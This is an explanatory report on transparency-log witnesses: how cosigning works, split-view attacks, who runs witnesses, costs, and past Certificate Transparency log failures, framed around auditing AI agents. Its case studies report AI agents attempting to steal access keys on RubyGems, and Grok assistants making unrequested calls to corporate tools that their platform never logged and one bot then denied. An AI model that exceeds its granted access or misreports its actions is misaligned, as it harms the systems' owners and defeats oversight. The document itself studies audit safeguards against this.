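# Who operates log witnesses, and why competing AI providers would participate

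## What a log witness does

A log witness is an outside party that signs each new state of an append-only log, so that the log's owner cannot show different histories to different people. This kind of log, called a transparency log, is a list of records whose owner can prove that a given record is in it and that nothing earlier has changed. The best-known transparency logs hold web certificates, which browsers use to recognise websites. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes another, which Google keeps for code packages in the Go programming language. An AI provider, a company that runs AI models or agents as a service, could keep the same kind of log of what its agents do on other people's systems.

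A dispute from 2026 helps show why anyone would want a log witness. On 11 May, malicious packages began to flood RubyGems, the public registry where Ruby programmers download code, and the registry suspended new sign-ups for several days. In September a non-profit, the Nightingale Collective, attributed the flood to agents run by OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the Collective reported that the agents had run their own code on a related documentation server and tried to exploit an unknown flaw to steal users' access keys. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information".

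The two accounts rest on different records. The Collective worked from public traces the agents left, such as the letters "oai" in hundreds of package and author names. OpenAI relied on its own review. Any internal records OpenAI and RubyGems have of those days are stored on their own machines. Each can edit its own records, and neither can show the other that it hasn't. A witness addresses that doubt and little else.

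### Root hashes and checkpoints

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the systems described here, and does it so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same result. Suppose a log holds four records, *a* to *d*. The owner hashes each one, then hashes the hashes together in pairs until one is left:

$$h_{ab} = H(H(a)\,\|\,H(b)), \quad h_{cd} = H(H(c)\,\|\,H(d)), \quad R_4 = H(h_{ab}\,\|\,h_{cd})$$

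Here $\|$ means "joined to". $R_4$ is the root hash, and changing one letter in any of the four records changes it. The owner signs the root hash together with the log's size, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a checkpoint also includes a timestamp and takes up 112 bytes, however long the log grows.

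Now the owner adds records *e* and *f*. The new root is $R_6 = H(R_4\,\|\,h_{ef})$. Someone who kept $R_4$ needs only one more hash, $h_{ef}$, to recompute $R_6$ and compare it with the root in the new checkpoint. If the two match, the first four records are still the ones that produced $R_4$. The extra hash is the consistency proof, and checking it doesn't require seeing any records. Most log sizes need more than one hash, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the size, so a log of twenty million records needs about two dozen, which take up less than a kilobyte.

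### One round of cosigning

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, one of a set of open specifications that log builders share, defines the exchange between a log and a witness. For example, a witness may have last signed the log at size 4, and the log has since grown to size 6.

1. The log's server sends the witness the old size, the consistency proof and the new checkpoint, which bears the owner's signature.
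2. The witness checks that the signature comes from a log it knows and that 4 really is the size it last signed. If the server gave another number, the witness refuses and replies with the right one.
3. The witness takes $R_4$ from its own storage, combines it with the $h_{ef}$ it has just received, and compares the result with the root in the new checkpoint. If they differ, it refuses. It may keep the request, since a failed proof under a valid signature could be evidence of misconduct.
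4. If they agree, the witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one, and only then sends back its cosignature, which includes the time.

The specification requires a witness to check and store each new version of the log in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrived at almost the same moment, one for a longer version and one for a shorter, the witness could check both before storing either. It could then store the shorter version last, leaving its latest version without the most recent records.

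A witness also cannot detect whether an owner rewrote the log before the witness first encountered it. At that first contact, the witness has no earlier state to compare, so the protocol has the log send an empty proof, and the witness accepts the log's current state.

The log's server attaches the cosignatures it has collected to the proof that a record is in the log. A user's software can then check everything without contacting anyone. The software accepts the checkpoint only if enough witnesses it trusts have signed it. The required number is called the quorum.

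### The split view

Suppose a provider's log holds four records when its agent does something embarrassing on a customer's system. The provider writes two versions of the fifth record. It sends the customer, whose own servers recorded the event, a log in which record five reads "agent requested access keys". It sends a regulator a log in which record five reads "agent read a public page".

Both versions correctly extend $R_4$, carry the provider's valid signature, and let the provider prove that the fifth record is included. In this situation, called a split view, the customer and the regulator can each run every available check and find nothing wrong, because each sees a valid log.

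The *tlog checkpoint* specification forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, and such a pair would prove that the log's owner broke the rule. But someone has to obtain both checkpoints, and the customer and the regulator may never compare theirs. Gossip protocols have users swap checkpoints among themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost none in use.

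If both of the provider's readers require a cosignature from the same honest witness, the witness signs whichever version of the log it receives first, say the one with the true fifth record. When the provider submits the other version, the witness sees a log of the same size with a different root and refuses to sign. Adding more records to the false version doesn't help, because no consistency proof can connect the root the witness has stored to a log built on the false record. The regulator therefore receives the false version without a cosignature, and its software rejects it.

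An honest owner also benefits from witnesses, because it cannot prove its honesty alone. Any signature or proof it offers covers only the history it is showing, and a dishonest owner can offer the same for each of several histories. Meiklejohn and colleagues state formally that if users talk only to the log's server, the server can always keep a separate log for each user and behave correctly within each. An honest owner's signing key can also be stolen, and the thief can then show a false log to one chosen victim without the owner knowing.

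### Who stores, sees and vouches for what

Four parties do distinct jobs around a log, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

| Party | Stores | Sees | Vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log operator | All records and their hashes | Everything | That this is the log's current state |
| Witness | The latest checkpoint of each log | Sizes, root hashes and proofs | That the log has only grown since the witness last signed |
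| Mirror | A full public copy | Every record | The same as a witness, and that the copy is stored and available |
| Monitor | Whatever its search requires | The records it reads | Nothing by signature; it raises alarms |

For web certificates, one organisation issues the certificate and another may run the log. An AI provider that logged its own agents would both write the records and sign the checkpoints. *CLL* (2026), a draft internet standard for logs of that kind, assumes this arrangement and defines the witness as a party other than the operator.

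A witness can confirm that a record has not changed, but if the operator deletes its files, the witness has only a root hash, from which nobody can recover the records. A mirror costs more to run, but it also keeps a copy of the records. *Transparency Log Mirrors* allows a mirror to sign only after it has safely stored every record up to the checkpoint. For agent logs, a mirror would also reduce confidentiality, because it reads and republishes every record, while a witness reads none of them.

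Of the parties in the table, only monitors have the job of judging the records. Valsorda's example is a public directory of encryption keys. The log proves which key the directory gave out for an address, but only the owner of that address can say whether the key is the right one. He writes that such logs are useless unless someone looks at them. The designers of Sigsum, a log for signed fingerprints of software, give the same warning and say monitoring is often overlooked.

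Witnesses don't by themselves guarantee that monitors see what users see. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attack in which the log adds a bad record and a user accepts it, because the proof leads to a properly cosigned checkpoint. The log keeps serving the monitor an older checkpoint, also properly cosigned. The monitor never sees the bad record, or sees it far too late, and no signature proves that anyone broke a rule. Dating the checkpoints helps, because a monitor can then reject an old one. A discussion on the Sigsum mailing list raised another gap. If the user and the monitor trust entirely different sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. The current witness protocol still marks the monitors' side as unfinished. One suggestion is that monitors should collect more cosignatures than users do.

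### A cosigned record can still be false

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a cosignature as a statement that, as of the stated time, a given root hash belongs to the largest consistent version of the log that the signer has seen. It does not make the records true or complete. A signer that wants to assert more, for instance that it has also copied the records, must say so separately.

An operator can log a lie, which the witness will then help preserve. The operator can also leave things out of the log, and a case from November 2026 shows what that might look like for agents. *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (NewCore, 2026) reports that two assistants made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI sent 31 unrequested calls over five days to calendars, mailboxes and other work tools at NewCore, a security company. When asked, one bot denied having made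 any calls, and the bots' own platform had logged none of them. NewCore knew about the calls only because its gateway, an ordinary checkpoint that all its agents' requests pass through, had held and recorded each one. NewCore sells that gateway, so it has a commercial interest in telling the story, but it also reports that xAI's support staff confirmed the background feature behind the calls.

If a witness had cosigned xAI's log throughout those five days, every signature would have been valid and the 31 calls would still have been missing. The gap was exposed because another party kept its own log. This suggests that witnessing is most useful when both sides of an interaction keep witnessed logs, because an entry missing from one can then be found in the other, and neither side can alter its log afterward.

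In the RubyGems dispute, cosignatures from May would have let OpenAI show in September that a record of its agents' actions was four months old and unaltered. They could not have shown that the record was accurate when OpenAI wrote it, and people would still have argued over the word "benign".

### Where the idea came from

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed witness cosigning for any body whose signature many computers trust, such as a certificate issuer or software update service. They worried that a thief could steal such a body's key and use it quietly against a few victims. If users' software also requires cosignatures, the thief must either steal the witnesses' keys too or show the forgery to an honest witness, so the attack is no longer secret. Syta and colleagues did not expect witnesses to recognise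 every false statement, but they expected that making each statement visible to outsiders would be enough of a deterrent.

The CoSi protocol was designed for very large groups of witnesses. Collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, so CoSi arranged them in a tree and combined their signatures along it into a single signature of roughly 100 bytes. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. But CoSi required the witnesses to work together in every round, and it let the authority they were checking decide who belonged to the group.

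Meiklejohn and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, dropped the large group of witnesses and most of the machinery it required. To make witnesses as easy as possible to recruit, they required little storage, allowed periods offline and removed all contact between witnesses. Each witness signs alone, and the user's software collects the signatures and decides how many it needs and from which witnesses. In their simulation, checking a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds and signing took about 90. The simulation ran on a single workstation with an artificial network delay, so these figures give some idea of the computation involved but don't measure the labour of keeping a service running for years. In today's protocol, the log collects the signatures instead of the user's software, but the witness's task is nearly the same. Valsorda added witnessing to his key directory with 43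 new lines of code and a delay of less than a second.

Both papers suggested candidates for the role, some of whom were competitors of the party they would be watching. Syta and colleagues imagined each new web certificate carrying the cosignatures of all other willing certificate issuers, of which there were hundreds. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggested that the operators of certificate logs, who must be independent of one another anyway, could witness each other's logs. They proposed these operators because their logs already appear on an official list that changes slowly, so all users would know the same set of witnesses.

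## Who runs witnesses and logs, what it costs, and who pays

Neither proposal came about in that form. In late 2026, a log owner who wants outside cosignatures can turn to about half a dozen organisations. Most are small, and half offer only test or staging systems. A staging system runs much like the real service, but its operator doesn't promise to keep it running.

### The present witness operators

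TrustFabric, a Google team that also maintains much of the software other people use to run logs, started the first witness networks. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, several participants ran the team's OmniWitness program, which watched logs for Go packages, Android and other software. Adding each new log to every participant's list and keeping everyone's software up to date was a serious problem. TrustFabric then built the ArmoredWitness, a small plug-and-play device with open-source hardware and software. Trusted custodians host fifteen of them.

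Transparency.dev still counts that network as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates it. Spreading the devices around makes it harder to coerce the team, but fifteen cosignatures from the network give someone who distrusts Google little more assurance than one.

Other organizations have since set up their own witnesses. Google, Geomys (*The Navigli Staging Witness*) and IPng Networks (*Certificate Transparency*) publish terms for their witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) lists three more companies whose witnesses Sigsum's tools already trust.

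| Operator | Kind of body | Stage | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustFabric | Team at Google | Development and staging; production in preparation in April 2026 | Best effort; the development witness may vanish without notice |
| Geomys | Firm that maintains open-source software | Staging | Uptime monitoring but no pagers; "decent odds" of bugs |
| IPng Networks | Three named operators | Testing and staging; production has no launch date | Best effort, with support until 21 December 2029 |
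| Glasklar Teknik | Open-source software firm | Production | Part of a built-in Sigsum trust policy |
| Mullvad VPN | Seller of private internet connections | Production | Part of the same policy |
| Tillitis | Maker of security hardware | Production | Part of the same policy |

A trust policy is a short file that lists the logs and witnesses whose signatures count, together with the quorum. Sigsum's tools include several ready-made policies, all of which were for testing until recently. In the first policy to use production systems, Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad run the two logs, and those two companies and Tillitis run the three witnesses. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. For now, every production witness in the table belongs to this corporate family.

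Outside the family, people build on test systems. Valsorda's key directory, which Geomys runs as a live service, accepts a checkpoint if any two of three witnesses have signed it: Google's development witness, one of Mullvad's, and Geomys's own. Google warns developers not to rely on its development witness for any reason. Geomys also owns the log, so it controls one of the two signatures it needs. Valsorda built the directory as a worked example for other programmers, so it may be unfair to expect more of it, but it shows how few candidates there were when he looked for witnesses in December 2025.

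### How the Witness Network's lists work

A witness signs only for logs already on its list, so someone on the witness's side has to add each new log. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) quotes Valsorda, the keynote speaker at a 2025 gathering of log builders, on this dependence: "the hard part is the part that you can't build alone".

The Witness Network, which collects public witnesses, tries to make that part routine by keeping open lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically. Valsorda got his directory's log onto the testing list by proposing three lines of text giving the log's public key, the number of requests it would send in a day (1,440, or one a minute) and a contact address. A handful of witnesses then began accepting the log, and he picked his three from them.

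The network has several lists, and each operator chooses which to load. Google's development witness takes only the testing list. Its staging witness also takes a staging list whose name suggests a ceiling of 4,000 logs and 10 requests a second. IPng's staging witness accepts that list and a larger one, for 40,000 logs and 100 requests a second. If either list is full, its ceiling allows each log about one request every seven minutes. An AI agent can do a lot in that time, and its provider could still rewrite the record of those actions until the next cosignature. IPng has load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs at 600 requests a second, so the ceilings seem to reflect caution more than a hard limit.

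New entries spread quickly. IPng's testing witness fetches its list every 3 minutes, Geomys's witness every 15, and Google updates several times a day. Sigsum has added the same automatic fetching to the scripts it provides for setting up a witness. Operators no longer have to edit anything when a new log appears, which fixes much of the trouble that OmniWitness had.

It also gives some power to the maintainers who accept or refuse changes to the lists. Once they add a log, it gains several witnesses without its operator having to ask any of them. If they refuse, the log's operator has to approach each witness operator separately, which is slower but possible, since Google's team takes direct requests. The maintainers can't make a witness sign a rewritten history. Their power to exclude logs would matter more if rival companies came to depend on the lists, because whoever reviews these three-line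 requests would then have to deal with disputes over a company's log.

Whoever writes the user's trust policy has the separate power to choose whose cosignatures count. To check version 1.2.1 of age, a file-encryption tool, users had to copy a policy from the instructions and save it as a file. For version 1.3.1, they only type the name of Sigsum's built-in policy. They can still install a different policy, but most will presumably use the one in the instructions. If the Sigsum project leaves a new witness out of its policies, that witness's cosignatures will make no difference to these users, even if it signs every checkpoint correctly.

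### What a witness costs

A witness needs very little storage. pkg.go.dev's *Witness* (2025) documents witness software that keeps one checkpoint per log in SQLite, a lightweight single-file database. At a generous kilobyte per log, the 50,000 logs in IPng's test would take up only 50 megabytes. Valsorda concludes that operators can afford to run a witness for free, as a public benefit, because it has so little to store and no records to read.

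His own firm's setup supports his claim. The Geomys witness runs in the same process as the firm's staging certificate logs, on a server that Geomys already pays for, and its signing keys are ordinary files on an encrypted disk. Google's staging witness has a more elaborate setup, with servers in several regions in front of Spanner, Google's distributed database, but the protocol doesn't require this.

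The expensive part is having people on call. Google monitors its staging witness but doesn't page anyone when it fails. Geomys doesn't page anyone either, and IPng promises only its best effort. A log owner who depends on witnesses will eventually want the on-call staff that all three leave out, because a checkpoint that can't reach its quorum is useless to users. Geomys runs *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, a free service that sends a test checkpoint to a witness and checks for a fresh signature. That tells an operator that a witness is down, but someone still has to fix it. None of these operators gives a figure for the staff time.

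The equipment for a witness would cost almost nothing for a company that runs AI models for paying customers, and the engineer on call for it would probably already be on call for something else. If AI providers decline to witness each other's logs, expense is unlikely to be the real reason.

### What a certificate log costs

Running a log takes more work than running a witness. The best figures come from Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs in which certificate authorities (CAs) record the web certificates they issue. A CT log has to store every certificate it accepts and let anyone read all of them.

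Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues most of the world's web certificates, ran logs of the original 2013 design for years. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put their yearly cloud bill at "approaching seven figures". He blamed the design's reliance on a relational database. Let's Encrypt had to split its log into shards, each covering the certificates that expire in one six-month period, and a single shard still reached 7 to 10 terabytes. A test log failed when it hit a 16-terabyte limit in the database software. Programs trying to download the whole log overwhelmed the database repeatedly, and serving them required large machines with fast disks and plenty of memory.

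MerkleMap, a company that keeps its own searchable copy of the logs, doesn't believe the figure. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* prices 20 terabytes of Amazon database storage, about a year's worth of certificates, at $27,600 a year. It allows $100,000 to $200,000 for the whole database system on Amazon's cloud, or less than $20,000 on rented hardware. The remaining $800,000 would have to be charges for data leaving Amazon's network, which Aas never mentions. MerkleMap also points out that Amazon Web Services is a top-level sponsor of Let's Encrypt, which by MerkleMap's account means giving at least $500,000. It suspects that Let's Encrypt either doesn't pay the full price or pays it to the wrong supplier.

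Part of this objection reads Aas loosely. He said the biggest expense was keeping the data in a relational database, not disk space, and he listed the costly machines this requires. Let's Encrypt also kept more than one year's shards online at once, so 20 terabytes may be too low. MerkleMap also has a grievance, having quarrelled with the competing design's author over security reports.

Its point about bandwidth is harder to dismiss because Cloudflare, which also operates CT logs, lists the high cost of bandwidth alongside databases of 5 to 10 terabytes. In Metalnem's Hacker News discussion, *Running a Certificate Transparency log*, the commenter agwa wrote that some operators were spending upwards of $100,000 a year, an outside estimate that falls between the two camps. The cost of the older logs probably varied widely with the hosting, and Let's Encrypt has not published a breakdown that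 would settle the question.

The replacement, Sunlight, is far cheaper by any estimate. Valsorda wrote this log software with Let's Encrypt's sponsorship. It stores a log as plain files called tiles, each containing 256 hashes or 256 certificates. A full tile never changes, so any web server can serve it and any cache can keep a copy, without a database computing an answer for each reader. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* describes a second saving. The older software used a cluster of machines that had to elect a leader before writing anything. Sunlight uses one machine, because a CA that can't reach one log sends its certificate to another.

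Valsorda (2025), in *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, gives an unusually full account of the cost of such a log. Geomys pays £7,760 (about $10,350) a year for Tuscolo. The server is a refurbished machine with 24 processor cores and four large solid-state drives. It cost £5,250, which the yearly total evidently spreads over about three years. The remaining cost, £500 a month, covers space in a London data centre, 500 megabits a second of bandwidth, and operational support.

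Valsorda bought a far larger server than the log needed. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the log was using 2 cores, 300 megabytes of memory, 260 gigabytes of disk and about 250 megabits a second of bandwidth. By June, *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* reported that it was sending out between 400 and 800 megabits a second, around or above the amount included in the original price. Valsorda says extra bandwidth is cheap, and he advises new operators to start with one terabyte of storage and have a plan for reaching three.

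The $10,350 excludes wages at Geomys and the cost of writing Sunlight, which Let's Encrypt had already paid for. Valsorda thinks one person working office hours can meet the browsers' requirement of 99% uptime, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime every three months. That person has to follow the browser makers' policies and a mailing list, update the software, open new shards each year and stay for at least three years. Let's Encrypt expected its own new logs to cost more than Tuscolo but far less than its old ones.

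### Who pays, and what happens when they stop

CAs run most CT logs out of self-interest. Chrome requires each certificate to appear in two separate logs, so a CA that can't find two working logs can't issue usable certificates. In *Introducing Oak, a Free and Open Certificate Transparency Log*, Aas said in 2019 that running a log would help Let's Encrypt "take control of our destiny". Let's Encrypt was issuing more than a million certificates a day and didn't want to depend entirely on other people's logs.

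A CA in that position will keep an interest in logs as long as it stays in business, but it can lose interest in a particular one. In 2021, Let's Encrypt decided to delete old shards, partly to save money (Porada 2021, *Retiring Let's Encrypt Testflume and Oak 2019/2020 CT shards*). In December 2025, it announced that the whole Oak log would stop accepting certificates and asked other CAs to switch to two new Sunlight logs, Sycamore and Willow (McPherrin 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). Other CAs had to change their settings, and anyone who monitored the logs needed compatible software. The change was still much more orderly than technical failures have been, because Let's Encrypt needed logs for its own certificates and built the replacements before it closed Oak.

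Oak also provides the clearest case of a competitor paying. Sectigo (2019), which described itself as the world's largest commercial CA, agreed to cover a large portion of the new log's costs for one year, even though Let's Encrypt gives away certificates and Sectigo sells them. Sectigo explained that very few logs could handle high volumes, and that if one or two of them went offline, CAs might be unable to issue certificates that Chrome would accept. Sectigo already ran a log, but one log could not satisfy a rule that requires two. Helping a rival was one way to protect its own business, and presumably brought it some good publicity.

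Sectigo's announced sponsorship lasted a year, but Oak stayed open for more than six, probably because its owner needed it and could find other money. When Let's Encrypt introduced Sunlight, it thanked Amazon Web Services for supporting its log operation and did not mention Sectigo. If only Sectigo had wanted the log, it might well have closed when the sponsorship ended. Sectigo also paid for capacity, and the arrangement did not involve either company checking the other, which would be harder to ask of a rival.

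Large companies pay for much of the rest. Google employs the TrustFabric team, and its Chrome division supported the development of Sunlight. Amazon supports Let's Encrypt's logs. On a smaller scale, Mullvad pays for Glasklar Teknik's work on Sigsum, according to the project, and Glasklar leads its maintenance. Such funding is steady but can end when a company reviews its budget. If Mullvad stopped paying, the software would survive, because anyone may copy it and continue its development. But Sigsum could lose its lead developers at the same time as some of its production logs and witnesses, because the same group of companies supports them all.

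A witness that shuts down can also cause trouble for people who bought something years earlier. Tillitis sells a small security device, the TKey, with a stored proof that the device is genuine. *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, by the developer mchack-work, describes what could happen if the witness that cosigned the proof later stops running. Tillitis removes the witness from its trust policy, a customer buys a device that has been sitting in stock, and the check fails although nothing is wrong with the device. Under Rudberg's rule, Sigsum's built-in policies never change after release, so old proofs stay valid, but users' software also keeps trusting a key that perhaps nobody is guarding any more.

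Donations fill some of the funding gaps. As of September 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* still included an appeal for sponsors and gifts. A log can survive the loss of one donor, but enough donors can leave separately that it loses its funding without anyone having decided to close it. Making logs cheaper to run helps more than fundraising does, because a non-profit that needs $10,000 a year can survive a bad year more easily than one that needs several hundred thousand.

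Some people run logs because they want to. Valsorda wrote in 2025 that he was paying for the Tuscolo log himself, partly to show how cheaply one could be run, and that he would keep it going with or without funding. He half-jokingly suggested that a CA or browser maker could pay for a second one. His firm is funded by retainers from five technology companies for maintaining other open-source software, so those companies indirectly pay for the log too.

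IPng calls its witnesses a courtesy. IPng Networks' earlier post *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes putting one production log on the author's own machine and another on a colleague's. Services like these depend on a few people's health, jobs and enthusiasm. IPng sensibly publishes an end date at least three years away and extends it every year, so a log owner who relies on one of its witnesses should have time to find another.

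Paid service is the least developed of these arrangements. Google invites anyone who wants a service-level agreement, a contract that guarantees a certain availability, to get in touch, but it lists no prices. Valsorda has met suspicion just for considering the idea. In the discussion under the Tuscolo announcement, Pierre Barre complained that Valsorda was already talking about invoicing companies for guarantees on his log, and saw this as a sign that shared infrastructure was turning into a personal venture. A contract would oblige someone to respond to outages, but it would also make the witness dependent on the log owner it is supposed to check. If the owner stopped paying, the log would lose its cosignatures unless the owner had arranged others. Paid witnesses for AI agent logs would have the same problem.

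### Free riders

All these arrangements have to cope with free riders, who use a shared service without helping to pay for it. CT makes free riding very easy. Let's Encrypt lets every publicly trusted CA write to its logs, and Valsorda's log, Tuscolo, takes in every certificate that Let's Encrypt issues. A CA that has never run a log benefits from Tuscolo as much as one that has.

Operators can't easily charge readers either, because Chrome's log policy forbids them to "impose any conditions on retrieving or sharing data from the log". When Valsorda launched Tuscolo, he made programs that didn't include an email address in their requests share a limit of 75 requests a second. Andrew Ayer, who has monitored CT logs for years, replied that even this seemed to break the policy. The rule is sensible, because a log isn't very transparent if its operator can turn readers away. But it means that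 companies that download whole logs and sell services based on them add to the bandwidth bill without having to pay any of it.

The result was a shortage of independent log operators. Valsorda described the list as "uncomfortably short" for a couple of years, although almost every website benefits from it. Sectigo had made a similar complaint in 2019. The system kept going because a few participants were big enough to gain from running an extra log even if everyone else used it for free. Let's Encrypt and Google were in this position, as was Sectigo for at least a year. A small CA had no comparable reason to contribute, and it could reasonably expect the large participants to keep running logs.

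Sunlight made free riding less of a problem, though no harder, because a service that costs $10,000 a year needs only one willing firm or a few enthusiasts. A basic witness costs even less, and people already volunteer to run them. Production witnesses with someone on call and no corporate ties to the other witnesses are still expensive and in short supply. CAs pay for logs because Chrome would otherwise reject their certificates. The witness operators in the table mention no customers under similar pressure.

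To get his log onto the testing list, Valsorda had to submit a key, a rate and a contact address. He did not have to witness anyone else's log in return, though Geomys does so anyway. An AI provider could submit the same three items today for a log of its agents' actions and collect cosignatures from Google, Geomys and IPng without paying for them or ever signing a rival's checkpoint.

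## How Certificate Transparency logs failed and were retired

A provider that did this would depend on its witnesses to stay in service and never sign two conflicting histories. Production witnesses are too new to have much of a record, but CT logs have a decade of public failures, and several organisations run both logs and witnesses.

*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (Ayer, 2025) counts 23 failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log was permanently removed from the system. Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a monitor that caught some of the failures.

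In nearly half of the failures, a log did not meet its commitment to include a certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. A log of the original design makes this commitment by returning a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) immediately when a CA submits a certificate, and it adds the certificate to its tree later. The CA normally puts the SCT inside the certificate, where browsers look for it.

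| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued an SCT but never included the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log included certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| An outage lasted several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed checkpoints that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| A record didn't match its hash in the tree | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder may have taken the signing key | 1 | 1 |

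Ayer blames six failures on logs promising to add certificates before adding them. A log that accepts certificates faster than it can add them builds up a queue, which it may lose or fail to clear before the deadline. Let's Encrypt (2025) gave this risk as one of its reasons for closing its older logs. Ayer blames six more failures on databases, which are slow to recover and have size limits that a log can reach. The cause of four others is unknown, though he suspects the queue there too. He attributes two to fragile configuration, two to cosmic rays (which can flip a bit in a computer's memory), and one each to manual administration, a shortage of resources and a break-in.

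He recommends three design rules. A log shouldn't return an SCT until it has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the certificate. It should keep its data in plain files instead of a database. And its software should catch configuration mistakes, such as two servers writing to one log. He estimates that these rules would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Twelve matches the number of queue and database failures, and adding the four unexplained failures and the two configuration errors gives 18.

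### Conflicting histories at Venafi

Venafi, which sells software for managing keys and certificates, opened its log in 2015 and stored the backups on S3, Amazon's storage service. On 28 February 2017, S3 went down. That evening Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, published two checkpoints from the log that no consistency proof could connect. (STH stands for signed tree head, CT's name for a checkpoint.) Venafi replied with a timeline, in GMT:

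1. At 17:36 the log made its last successful backup. From 17:38 the backups failed, but the log kept adding certificates.
2. At 18:42 it published a correct checkpoint covering 90,167 certificates.
3. At 18:55 Amazon's automatic scaling system shut down the machine.
4. At 22:22 the recovery process loaded the old backup, and the log signed a checkpoint for 90,161 certificates. It published this a minute later.
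5. At 22:25 Venafi noticed and stopped the machine.
6. At 22:32, with the right data restored, the log published a new checkpoint for 90,167 certificates.

Nine monitors received the false checkpoint. Google's two monitors missed it because they happened to check the log just before and just after those two minutes.

Everyone accepted that this was an accident, but they disagreed about the penalty. Ben Laurie of Google wanted to spare the log if Venafi could show that every certificate in the false tree was also in the real one, since that would satisfy the intent of the system. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team worried that the log might have issued an SCT during the incident and then lost the certificate. Laurie answered that any log could do that at any time, and Venafi said it had issued no SCTs in that period.

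Ayer's argument was harder to answer. A log can't take back a signature, so any monitor that later came across the false checkpoint would report Venafi for rewriting history. To prevent that and save just one log, the CT community would have to invent a way to revoke checkpoints and build it into everyone's software.

Chrome removed Venafi's first log. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) estimated that fewer than 2,000 certificates might need replacing and praised Venafi for its openness. Venafi later disclosed that a similar outage on 13 March had caused similar trouble. Its second log was already being tested when the first failed, and Chrome added it that June.

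A witness could have greatly reduced the harm from this accident, though it would not have stopped Venafi's log from signing two contradictory checkpoints. A witness that had cosigned the 18:42 checkpoint would have refused to cosign the shorter one at 22:22, and software that required its cosignature would have rejected the false history.

### A flipped bit in Yeti2022

DigiCert, a commercial CA, ran a log called Yeti, whose Yeti2022 shard held certificates due to expire in 2022. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter calculated a root hash from the shard's first 65,569,149 certificates, and it did not match the one the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), a post on Ayer's blog, traces the fault to a single record, number 65,562,066.

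DigiCert said that the record had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the tree. Ayer checked this by calculating the correct hash and flipping its bits one at a time. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte produced the hash in the tree.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to either find a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is computationally infeasible, or sign a corrected root for a size it had already signed, which would have created a split view. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Chrome retired the shard anyway, because the bad record would have kept interfering with monitors' checks.

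### Why certificates outlive their logs

Websites whose certificates had SCTs from Yeti2022 didn't have to do anything. Ayer explains that Chrome and Apple set two conditions for the SCTs inside a certificate. At least one must come from a log the browser currently approves, and a minimum number must come from logs the browser approved when they issued the SCTs. In 2021 the minimum ranged from two for a certificate valid for 180 days to five for the longest-lived certificates, because a longer life gives more logs time to fail.

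Suppose a certificate carries SCTs from Yeti2022 and from another log, B. When Chrome retires Yeti2022, it still counts the old SCT towards the minimum of two, and B provides the required SCT from a live log, so the certificate keeps working. If B also fails before the certificate expires, the certificate has no SCT from a live log and the website needs a new certificate. Ayer considers this risk small compared with the other reasons for replacing certificates in bulk, such as a browser ceasing to trust a CA.

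He also explains why the old SCT still counts toward the minimum even though its log is no longer trusted. The minimum exists to make CAs keep a spare SCT, and the browser relies on the live log for assurance that the certificate is public.

### The key that DigiCert had to assume was stolen

Rowley (2020) reported in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that an intruder broke into the systems behind DigiCert's second log, CT2, on the evening of 2 May 2020. DigiCert managed the log's servers with Salt, a program that sends commands to many machines from one master server. The master was reachable from the whole internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log. A recently disclosed flaw in Salt let anyone send the master commands without logging in.

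The intruder could have sent a command that fetched the log's signing key. Rowley doubted that this had happened, because the intruder had made no effort to hide and was busy running other services on the machines. But DigiCert couldn't prove that the key was safe, so it assumed the key had been stolen and stopped accepting certificates on 3 May. This is the only key compromise in Ayer's count. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says the company had planned to stop signing with CT2 on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but had postponed the date after feedback from the industry.

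Anyone who stole CT2's key could forge SCTs for certificates that had never been logged. Chrome nevertheless retired the log as usual instead of removing it entirely. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that removal would have invalidated millions of certificates. Retirement broke none, because every certificate that relied on CT2 also had an SCT from a log in good standing.

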